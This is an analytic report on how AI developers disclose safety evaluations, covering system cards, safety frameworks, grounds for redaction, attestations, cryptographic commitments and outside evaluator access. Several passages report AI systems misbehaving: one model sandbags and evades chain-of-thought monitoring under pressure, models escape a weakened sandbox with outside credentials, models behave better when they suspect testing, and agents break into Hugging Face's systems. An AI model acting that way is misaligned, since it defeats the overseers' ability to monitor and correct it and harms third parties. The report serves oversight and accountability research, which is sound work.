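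This study is better evidence on such questions than the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known attempt to rank developers on openness. According to Reuel and colleagues, the Index's 2024 edition assessed 14 models on 100 indicators, ranging from training data to use. It checked risk evaluations only in broad terms, such as whether a developer demonstrated a risk at all. A company could score well on those indicators without giving readers enough information to check any result.

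### What companies promise in their frameworks

A system card is easier to judge when the developer has committed in advance to specific tests and thresholds. Those commitments belong in its safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

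The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice of any of the 12 on every criterion:

| Area | Median company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

As with the three biology reports, good practices existed but no company had adopted them all. The best practices were much weaker in risk analysis than in governance. One explanation the researchers offer is that companies can copy governance from other industries, while methods for measuring AI risk are still being developed.

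The specific weaknesses matter more than the low totals, because nuclear power is a demanding standard for a young industry. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable meaning, and phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Such wording makes a framework hard to enforce in California, because nobody can show that a company broke a promise to "consider" something. Some companies also weakened their commitments in later versions without recording what changed or why.

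The researchers scored what companies had written down, which can differ from what the companies do. A company could test its models thoroughly despite having a vague framework, or ignore a detailed one. System cards are the best public evidence of what companies do in practice.

### Biology in the newest reports

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which it released on September 22, 2026, distinguishes two levels of danger. A model with CB-1 capabilities can help with known chemical or biological weapons, and a model with CB-2 capabilities can help with novel ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

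The summary of its reasoning relies heavily on a comparison with an older model. Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released three weeks before, and it shared several weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. The new conclusion therefore depends on the soundness of the old one, and readers have to consult the earlier card to learn how serious those weaknesses were.

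In an outside review of that earlier judgement, the CB-2 decision for Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes that Anthropic used both automated tests and exercises with people. To MCNAIR's knowledge, the newest automated test for CB-2 appeared in the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, and the model had to design RNA sequences. MCNAIR can see only the tests that Anthropic reports. A complete list of evaluations would show whether Anthropic had stopped developing new automated tests or had not described them.

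Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from its system card on an exercise in which teams, including experts on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), used the model for research:

- No team's report, with this model or earlier ones, had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
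- Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage exercise believed that they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. So did 14 of 16 in a parallel exercise on rare earths.
- The model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how novel a minor variation was.

This evidence is much more informative than a multiple-choice test score, and the description of the model's failures is especially useful. The estimated time saved also rose by 79% between models released seven weeks apart, which suggests rapid progress.

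The figures rely on participants' guesses about how they would have done without the model, which are less reliable than a control group's results. People in the same team probably had similar experiences, so 16 participants may provide much less information than 16 independent results. Even if the results were independent, a 95% interval for 13 out of 16 would run from about 57% to 93%.

The larger problem, thezvi points out, is that Anthropic doesn't make clear what result would have triggered CB-2. The low feasibility scores suggest that the model is far from the threshold, while the time estimates suggest that it is approaching it quickly. A reader can't tell whether 30 working days would be acceptable if 15 is. The blogger agrees with Anthropic's decision but doubts that this method would detect when a model crosses the threshold.

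Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 helped readers by giving a threshold for each benchmark. The company now puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to hugobowne's summary of pages 15 to 45 of the Claude Mythos Preview system card (*Section 2*). This change is defensible because no single test settles whether a model is dangerous. Reed and colleagues also accept overall judgements, but recommend that developers publish in advance examples of evidence that would indicate a higher risk.

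Google has given the public a similar but shorter conclusion. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (July 2026) reported that a Google DeepMind executive said the company's models had not reached its critical threshold. She cited tests that Google runs throughout development and said Google would not launch a model that reached the threshold without suitable safeguards. Readers can't tell from an interview how close the models were to the threshold.

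### Unflattering results and corrections

Developers now publish many unfavorable results about their own models. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform on tests without being detected.

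OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason to publish this finding, which makes it more credible. The finding shows what Astra can do under pressure, but doesn't show that it deliberately underperformed on any ordinary test. It still affects how much readers should trust Astra's other results, because a lack of suspicious reasoning in its transcripts is now less reassuring than it was for Sol.

Anthropic has a related problem. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Anthropic counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside:

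| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

If each model ran once through 1,800 scenarios, the difference between the last two is about four scenarios and could easily be due to chance. The fall from 21% to 3.1% is far too large to be due to chance.

Besides chance, part of the improvement might come from models behaving well when they notice a test. Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Item-level results would help to distinguish this effect from real improvement. Anthropic could report the escape rate for runs in which the model voiced suspicion and for runs in which it didn't. If both rates were low, readers would have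 more reason to believe that the model had improved, although it could also have had suspicions that it didn't express.

Unflattering findings in a system card can be missing from the announcement that most people read. The safety paragraph in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) highlights the model's record score on an automated test of behaviour and mentions that the testing "still has limits". The executive summary of the system card also reports that, when tested as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model evaluated. A reader who saw only the announcement would have a more favourable impression of the model's safety.

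Some companies also publish corrections. In the changelog of the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic lowered the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, from 86.81% to 86.57%. An improved check had flagged 11 cases in which the model reached the answer in an unintended way. After Anthropic removed the leaked answers and reran those problems, the model still solved eight. The change is tiny, but it shows readers that the company inspected individual runs after publication and was willing to lower a published score.

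Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list gives one date for each card, such as October 13, 2026, for Gemini 4 Argon, the company's newest flagship. The list marks that card as "updated" but doesn't indicate what changed, so a reader who relied on the original version would have to compare the two. Any company that edits its reports could improve them with little effort by including a dated list of changes, as Anthropic does.

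The companies also differ in how much they write. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi called OpenAI's system card for an earlier model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's much longer cards. More companies now cover the same topics, at least in outline. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, describes methods and results for weapons, hacking and manipulation. Length is a poor measure of openness, however, because two hundred pages of averages would be harder to check than twenty pages with sample questions and the score for each item.

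### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes system cards, which each cover one new model, and risk reports, which cover all of its models together. According to hugobowne's summary, when a new model is "significantly more capable", Anthropic must discuss how it affects the previous risk report.

This arrangement lets Anthropic make its full argument once and then explain what has changed. The Opus 5.5 card, for example, refers to the August 2026 risk report for the judgement that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reviewed the argument's eight main claims and, according to thezvi, considered five unchanged. The model was better at acting covertly, which was relevant to a sixth claim but, in Anthropic's view, did not invalidate it. The model's greater abilities weakened the other two, but Anthropic believed it had more than enough evidence for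 its conclusion without them.

Numbering the claims in an argument helps readers because they can dispute one step without disputing the whole conclusion. But a company that reviews only the changes since its previous report may never ask whether the original argument still makes sense. A full reassessment on a fixed schedule would guard against this, provided it starts from the evidence instead of the previous report.

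### A threshold crossed in a securities filing

Anthropic's threshold for AI research applies when the company observes or expects a specified acceleration in its own progress. The system card for Mythos 5.2 stated that using the model internally did not speed up Anthropic's overall AI research and development by a factor of two. A post by thezvi objected that the evidence couldn't support such confidence. It cites a best estimate of 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and notes that 32 of 100 repeated fits of the statistical model gave a value of at least 2. METR had just estimated a factor of about 1.9, though for a later model that Anthropic was using internally.

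An estimate of 1.88 is below 2, so Anthropic's statement was more likely true than false on these figures. But a roughly one in three chance that it was false is too high for a developer that wants to rule out a danger. Readers could make this argument only because they had the interval as well as the estimate.

The day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. There it told investors that it had determined the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The filing doesn't strictly contradict the system card, because the card's statement was about the current model's effect. But anyone who read only the card would have missed the more important fact, which was in a document that most people interested in AI safety wouldn't think to read.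 A developer that reaches a threshold should say so in the impact assessment, or correct the assessment as soon as its judgement changes.

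## What may be withheld and what can stand in for it

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of their evidence, but each reason applies to only part of it. For example, a developer can safely publish how many of its test questions ask how to make a weapon, even if publishing the questions themselves could be dangerous. Most of the reasons are also much weaker when the evidence would go only to a regulator or auditor with secure storage. A developer that withholds something can usually offer a substitute, such as a harmless sample question or a statement from an independent body that has seen the material.

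### Grounds for withholding

#### Information hazards

A test of weapons knowledge needs hard questions and correct answers, so its answer key may also serve as instructions. McCaslin and colleagues give three examples of details developers should keep private: how to acquire chemical or biological weapons, how to complete critical steps in an attack, and facts about specific pathogens that aren't widely known. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* also warns of "attention hazards", where a report might alert an attacker to a method they hadn't considered, even if it doesn't explain how to carry it out.

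In a weapons evaluation, this reason for withholding applies to the questions, the answer key and the transcripts of successful runs, since those transcripts contain correct answers. It rarely applies to the average score, the margin of error, the number of refusals or the model version.

Whether to withhold item-level results is harder to decide. A list of right and wrong marks contains no biology, but an attacker could still use it if the marks were sorted by topic. In the fictional biology test, they would show that the model does best on questions about the mistakes that most often cause novices to fail. The developer could publish the marks under neutral labels such as "group A" and tell only a regulator what the labels mean.

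A developer withholds too much if it treats everything about a biology test as hazardous. The danger of a detail depends on how much it adds to what an attacker can already find. A question from a public benchmark adds very little, and the Forum recommends that developers fully report their methods and results on public benchmarks.

#### Contamination

Test questions often end up in training data, a problem called contamination. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models it examined, and another that found that leaked questions inflate scores more in larger models.

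If a model has already seen the questions in a test of dangerous knowledge, its inflated score tends to cause a false alarm. Such contamination is more dangerous in a test of behaviour, because the model may refuse those exact requests and comply with similar ones. A developer that knows the test content could also deliberately train its model to underperform on specific tasks or to behave safely only on those tasks, so *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends keeping the content secret from the developer.

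The risk of contamination is a reason to withhold questions, answers and any transcript that repeats them, but not scores, marks or methods. Nor is it a reason to keep the questions from a regulator that trains no models and can store them safely. Once a developer retires a test, perhaps because its models now get nearly everything right, it loses little by publishing the questions, unless they are themselves hazardous.

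#### Security of models and safeguards

A prompt that gets around a model's safeguards will often work for anyone who has it. ISED, the Canadian department, warns that publishing everything about a test of those safeguards would give the public a playbook for attacking the model. The exact rules of a filter, or details of how a company protects its model from theft, could also help attackers.

Developers can still report how many attacks they tried, how long they spent and how often the attacks worked. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues report 47 jailbreaking techniques and 240 hours of work by the testers without describing any of the techniques.

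Secrecy is hardest to justify after the developer has fixed the flaw. The Forum suggests sharing details more widely once a patch is in place, or after a set period such as 12 months. If nobody can fix the flaw, describing it helps attackers, but hiding it leaves users relying on a safeguard that doesn't work. The developer could at least disclose that the safeguard has a serious weakness without explaining how to exploit it.

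#### Trade secrets

The case for protecting trade secrets is strongest for elicitation methods. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which individual techniques, such as giving a model tools or prompting it to reason in steps, raised scores enough to rival those of significantly larger models. A company that discovers such a technique may gain as much as it would from a far more expensive training run. If it had to describe the technique in a system card, competitors could copy it for free.

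Full disclosure would therefore most disadvantage the companies that test most thoroughly. A company might respond by saving its best methods for its products and testing with weaker, well-known ones, so its published scores would understate the danger. A powerful elicitation method could also help attackers, so companies sometimes have both commercial and safety reasons to keep one secret.

Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but there wasn't enough consensus for the Forum to recommend it. The Forum suggests that developers could instead publish the number of hours they spent on elicitation or general principles, such as the use of tools.

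The main reply is that the meaning of a score can depend on these details. In the fictional biology test, the model scored six points below the experts, so a reader needs to know whether a better method would have closed the gap. The reader can't tell that from the number of hours, since a team can spend 200 hours on an approach that never works.

Anthropic argued in its Summer 2025 pilot sabotage risk report that Claude Opus 4 posed very little risk of sabotage, partly because it was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. The public version omitted Anthropic's estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4, along with some details of how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found that these were the only redactions material to its assessment, but supported keeping the information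 from the public because competitors could plausibly benefit from it.

The trade-secret argument is therefore a persuasive reason to withhold details from the public, but a weak reason to withhold them from a reviewer bound by confidentiality. Developers can also publish what a method achieved without explaining how it works. In another of STREAM's invented examples, a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with a more elaborate harness, and 63.7% when it also has more computing resources and the best of five attempts. A competitor would learn that the full setup adds about 16 points, but not how to build the harness.

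Of the reasons for withholding data, trade secrecy is probably the easiest to overuse, because a competitor might be interested in almost anything in a report. But an embarrassing result is not a trade secret, and a competitor gains nothing useful from learning that a model refused 100 questions or that its safeguards were on during the test.

#### Personal and licensed data

Experts who grade answers about weapons may want to stay anonymous, since someone might harass them or seek their help. McCaslin and colleagues let developers omit information likely to identify individual graders. Developers can still publish the number of graders, their qualifications and how often they agreed. If a group is so small that a job title would identify someone, the developer can describe the group as a whole.

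Some tests also contain material that belongs to someone else. The suppliers of prompts for AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, worked under strict non-disclosure terms. According to Trask and colleagues, the prompts did not circulate widely even within the working groups behind the benchmark. Hospitals may let researchers test a model on patient records only if the records never leave the hospital.

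A developer can create its own reason for secrecy by signing a restrictive contract and then citing it. For new tests, the developer could avoid this problem by negotiating the right to show the test material to regulators and auditors.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum sorts information from biological evaluations into three tiers, each with a different audience. It describes the scheme as preliminary thinking across its member companies, drawn from discussions among experts. An asterisk marks information whose tier may change depending on the evaluation's result.

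| Tier | Information |
|---|---|
| 1. Public | Research question; scientific domain; high-level methods; methods for public benchmarks; profile of human participants; models tested\*; example tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; results on public benchmarks; limitations |
| 2. Trusted networks | Full descriptions of the attackers and routes to harm\*; in-depth methods; detailed analysis and interpretation of results\*; elicitation methods\* |
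| 3. Private | Specific vulnerabilities of a model\*; training data; private datasets |

Trusted networks can include government agencies, selected researchers, key suppliers and other AI developers. The private tier is for those who need the information to guard against the risk, such as the developer, the evaluator and, where appropriate, a government agency.

Under this scheme, a company may share its in-depth methods with other developers but not with the public. Because those developers are its competitors, the company can't easily claim that a method it shares with them is a trade secret. It could still argue that publishing the method would help attackers.

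The Forum doesn't specify who decides which researchers to trust. If the developer decides, it could leave out a well-qualified critic.

#### When the result is alarming

Eight of the 18 kinds of information in the table, including the main findings and the names of the models tested, have an asterisk. If a model crosses a capability threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may withhold most of the potentially harmful information and publish only something general, such as the overall level of risk.

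Some experts cited by the Forum want more transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks an ability, since outsiders need to be able to check that claim and the details are less likely to be harmful. A transcript in which a model fails to explain a weapon is nearly useless to an attacker, while a successful explanation might serve as instructions. Readers need less proof when a company admits that its product is dangerous, because the admission is against its commercial interest.

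But the policy leaves the most alarming findings with the least public evidence. Suppose the fictional developer publishes its score, methods and a sample question when the model scores 54%. If the next model scores 75%, the developer might publish only the words "high risk". It would probably still release that model with stronger safeguards. Readers would then want evidence that the safeguards work, but much of that evidence is also sensitive.

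The Forum's advice on naming models is also inconsistent. It recommends naming the tested model if the public can already use it, but recommends against publishing which model was tested if the results reveal an exploitable vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk. A released model could meet both conditions. If its developer withheld the name, people could keep using a dangerous model without knowing about the finding.

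A dangerous result can justify sharing transcripts and methods only with a smaller audience, but not hiding the conclusion, the name of a released model, or the fact that the developer withheld material. Without those three facts, readers can't distinguish a developer that found a danger from one that tested poorly. A developer could also reduce this ambiguity by publishing, before the test, what it will disclose at each level of result.

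#### Canada's categories

ISED lists three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold: datasets with safety-critical content, insights from adversarial testing that could help attackers, and test sets at risk of contamination. The Forum's scheme covers the first two but doesn't mention contamination.

ISED's list of exceptions does not include trade secrets, possibly because ISED is advising every kind of evaluator, including governments and academics, while the Forum represents companies with products to protect. Still, the list shows that a workable set of exceptions can leave out commercial secrecy.

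ISED and the Forum also have different starting points. ISED's default is to maximise transparency, and evaluators decide what to take out. The Forum describes its approach as precautionary, with wider sharing only when there is high confidence that it won't cause harm. For an answer key to a weapons test, both approaches lead to the same result. For something like the number of failed runs, where the risk is low but unstudied, ISED's default favours publication, while the Forum's favours delay.

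ISED's categories mostly concern a test's design rather than its findings, so an alarming score wouldn't by itself justify secrecy. ISED also recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers, who may need to know exactly how an attack worked to stop it.

### Substitutes for publication

#### Sample questions and marked gaps

A harmless or redacted sample question gives readers an idea of a test's difficulty, but it can't show that the other questions are similar, that the answer key is correct or that the developer calculated the score properly. The developer also has an incentive to choose a question that makes the test look good. It can partly address this by reporting how the sample compares with the rest of the test. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, the sample question ranks in the 54th percentile for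 difficulty.

When a developer removes something from a report, it can mark the place and describe what is missing, as California's redaction rule requires. A note such as "Four steps of a laboratory protocol, about 600 words, removed because they could help someone make a weapon" is much more useful than a black bar, because a reader can judge whether the reason fits the material and can ask a regulator to look at it. But the developer writes the description, so it doesn't prove that the missing text supports the conclusion.

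#### Attestations

An attestation is a statement by an independent body that it has seen withheld material and whether that material supports the published claim. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report is a good example. Anthropic gave METR both the full and the redacted versions and asked it to comment publicly on four matters:

- what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much
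- whether METR agreed with the published reasons for removing it
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's interest in transparency
- whether any of the redactions were material to METR's disagreements with the report

METR replied that the redactions were small, that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, and that all of them concerned misuse or commercially sensitive information. It thought they were justified on balance. Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted version of its later sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

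An attestation can be as short as one sentence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states only that, except where it notes otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". Readers don't learn what was withheld or whether the companies had a good reason to withhold it.

The value of an attestation depends on what the independent body saw. "We have reviewed the evidence" could refer to 1,000 transcripts or to five that the developer picked. A useful attestation would list the kinds of files the body received, state who chose them and mention any request the developer refused. Even then, readers may have to take a lot on trust. For example, METR published the checklist of questions it put to Anthropic in 2025 but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

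Developers can also choose not to seek an attestation. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 risk report but had not. If attestations are optional, a company can skip any it expects to be unfavourable.

#### Delayed release

If a developer publishes its evidence later, readers eventually get the evidence itself instead of a substitute. Delay works well for a software flaw that somebody can fix or for test questions that the developer plans to retire, but badly for instructions that will be just as dangerous in ten years.

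Evidence disclosed after a delay may arrive too late to affect any decision. Anthropic released two of its recent models seven weeks apart, so after 12 months readers might be checking claims about a model that few people still use. Delayed disclosure can still discourage false claims, because the developer knows that outsiders will eventually see the data. This requires a firm date or a definite event, such as a patch, rather than a promise to publish "when it is safe to do so."

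#### A private test with a public twin

An evaluator can write 400 questions, divide them at random, publish 200 and keep the rest secret. Anyone can then inspect the published questions and repeat the test. Contamination is less likely to inflate the score on the private half, which ISED recommends using as a control.

Suppose a model scores 70% on the public half and 55% on the private half. The standard error of the difference is √(0.70 × 0.30/200 + 0.55 × 0.45/200), or about 0.048, so the 95% margin is about 9 points. The 15-point gap is too large to attribute to chance and suggests contamination. A 5-point gap could easily be chance, so a test of this size would miss mild contamination.

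Comparing scores on public and withheld questions works only if the two sets are alike. For weapons questions, the public set would have to cover a harmless subject, so a gap in scores might only mean that the model knows one subject better than the other. ISED also notes that developers can use published questions to generate similar training material. It concludes that evaluators must withhold a large proportion of the questions to reduce contamination substantially, though how large is still debated.

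The private half may not stay private once testing begins, because an outside evaluator who sends questions to a company's model through its usual online service also sends them to the company. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, tried to solve this with a "double-blind" test in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read it. The chip produces a signed record of the software it is running, which both sides can check. The developer then sends in the model, the evaluator sends in the questions, and the enclave releases only the results that both have agreed to.

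The team used this method to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit, graded the answers. The researchers call this the first such test to protect both a company's frontier-class model and another organisation's private benchmark.

The secrecy was not complete. The evaluators couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed and verified the record of the software. The method depends on the company running the computers not colluding with the chipmaker. Here Google supplied both the model and the computers, so the evaluators had to trust the company they were testing more than they would have with an independent host. The computing overhead was under 5%, and Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the main obstacles to wider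 use.

Double-blind testing removes much of the conflict between protecting a test and protecting a model. It doesn't help the public judge whether the hidden questions were good, so readers would still need a sample or an attestation.

#### Cryptographic commitments

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer fix the contents of a file now, keep the file secret, and prove later that it hasn't changed it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes how a company could publish a commitment and later open it for a regulator. In the fictional biology test, it would work like this:

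1. The developer puts the 200 questions, the answer key, the grading script and the marks for all 1,000 runs in one file.
2. It generates a long random number and adds it to the file.
3. It runs the result through a public hash function to get a short code, as it could with a preregistered plan. One version of SHA-3, a widely used function, always produces 56 characters.
4. It prints the code in its system card on the day it releases the model, and stores the file and the random number safely.
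5. A year later, a regulator asks for the file and the random number, runs them through the same function and compares the new code with the published one. If they match, the file is the one the developer had on release day.

The random number prevents guessing. Without it, if the file contained only the score as a whole percentage, anyone could calculate the codes for all 101 possible scores and see which one matched. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines the two properties a commitment needs. It must be "hiding", so that the code reveals nothing about the file, and "binding", so that nobody can feasibly find a second file that matches the same code.

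Anthropic has used this method for software vulnerabilities. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the company had found with the model. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published hashes of some of the reports and attack programs. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people affected. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company may later mark a finding as withdrawn or a duplicate, but it never removes a hash from its public list. This makes it harder for the company to drop a mistaken claim quietly.

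A commitment does not prove that the file is accurate or complete. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their hidden files "could be empty". A developer could invent all 1,000 marks and commit to them, or commit to several versions of its results and later open the most convenient one. Requiring one commitment per evaluation, alongside a public list of evaluations, would make it harder to choose between versions in this way.

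The commitment date also needs checking. Anthropic notes that the dates on its list come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. Outsiders can rely only on the date when someone else first saw the hash, so a developer should publish it immediately or send it to an independent body.

A more elaborate version, called a Merkle tree, lets a developer reveal one entry without revealing the rest. As *PrivaDE* (2025) describes it, the developer hashes each entry, then hashes the resulting codes in pairs, repeating this until one code remains. With 1,000 transcripts, that takes ten rounds. To prove that a transcript was in the original set, the developer reveals it and about ten of the intermediate codes.

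One weakness of the EU's code of practice is that the developer itself draws the random samples it sends to the AI Office. This could be fixed if the developer first committed to all 1,000 transcripts and the AI Office then chose which ones to open. The developer couldn't prepare flattering samples, because it wouldn't know which transcripts the Office would request. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking how companies train models, uses the same order, with the company posting its commitments before it learns which parts it must show.

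Researchers have also designed proofs that don't require opening the file. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes one that shows a score came from a particular committed model and a stated set of test data, without revealing the model's parameters. The test data is public in that design, so the proof would protect a company's trade secrets but not a set of weapons questions.

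A commitment is of little use unless someone can make the developer disclose the file behind it. If the developer loses the file or refuses to produce it, no one can recover its contents from the published code. A law or contract would therefore have to specify how long the developer must keep the file and who may demand to see it.

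## What outside evaluators may see and publish

A developer that can't safely publish its evidence can still show it to an outside evaluator. In the fictional biology test, an evaluator who read the transcripts could report, without revealing any questions about weapons, that refusals had lowered the score. This works only if the evaluator sees the right material, has time to study it and is free to publish the conclusion. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave a few evaluators much deeper access than usual, but kept considerable control over what those evaluators could publish.

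### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they get.

With "black-box" access, evaluators can send the model prompts and read its outputs, sometimes including its reasoning. The developer may also let them use a version that doesn't refuse requests. "Grey-box" access adds some internal data, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and lets evaluators train the model further. With "white-box" access, they can inspect and change the model's internal workings.

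The same paper sorts information about a developer's own evaluations into minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure. It combines these with the kinds of model access to form three levels, AL1 to AL3:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's evaluations | What an evaluator would learn in the fictional biology test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Assertions, such as whether any results conflict | The developer's word that its results agree with the evaluator's |
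| AL2 | Grey-box | Methods, number of questions, how much of the subject they cover, margins of error | There were 200 questions with five runs each, and safety training was in place |
| AL3 | White-box | Full reports with thresholds, transcripts, analyses of safeguards | The model refused in 100 runs |

At AL1, the evaluator has little more than the developer's word. For example, OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement can be true but misleading. If the fictional developer and an outside evaluator both tested a model that refuses dangerous questions, both would get low scores because of the refusals, and the developer could honestly confirm that the results agreed.

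An evaluator at AL2 could object that safety training had probably lowered the score, and one at AL3 could count the refusals. But the paper doesn't list answer keys or grading code even at AL3. The evaluator might have to regrade the answers by hand to discover that the grading script read only the first 200 words of each one.

Combining information and model access in a single scale is convenient but can be misleading. Someone who only wants to check a published score needs the transcripts and grades but doesn't need to alter the model's internals. A developer could therefore provide comprehensive information with only black-box access, which would carry less risk of someone stealing the model.

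The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it in practical terms. The code allows for "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, which Charnock and colleagues match to AL1, AL2 and AL3. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for the largest jumps or when a release decision depends on the results. This is their interpretation, and a developer could argue that AL1 is always enough.

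Time matters as much as access. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. In a week, they can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

Developers can protect sensitive transcripts by removing details that aren't central to the results, choosing evaluators with strong security, or requiring non-disclosure agreements. These agreements can also prevent an evaluator from telling the public what it found.

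### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, usually in its offices, with nearly the same access as an employee. Embedded evaluators can investigate whether a developer's safety claims are true, whereas the auditors that Illinois will require check compliance with the law.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, gives three reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. Some of the most serious risks arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Many serious risks also depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Finally, models may recognise that they are being tested.

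METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., GovAI, 2026). One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR noted that some would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

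The GovAI paper recommends that evaluators combine evidence from a company's systems, staff and documents, since each can expose gaps in the others. In the fictional biology test, the documents would include the transcripts, and interviews with staff might reveal that nobody had read them. With access to the systems, the evaluator could rerun the test on a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

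With this kind of access, evaluators see more trade secrets, sometimes by accident, and employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions elsewhere. Companies also worry that a court could force disclosure of documents they have shared with an evaluator. This is a practical concern for OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that California had sued the company, and that the state's Attorney General cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control".

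### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a hub for open-source AI. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. California's transparency reports cover only models that a developer makes available to others, so the public would not have learned about this model from them.

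OpenAI invited three researchers to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. On August 26, they published a 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It gave the public far more detail about how the agents cooperated than OpenAI's own report, but the investigators nearly missed some of their main findings.

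#### Six days instead of two

OpenAI first invited the team for two days, starting on July 29, then let them return twice to pursue unanswered questions, for a total of six days. They could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, where they stayed until 10 each night, according to a New York Times article published in The Indian Express as *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Reuters reported that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data.

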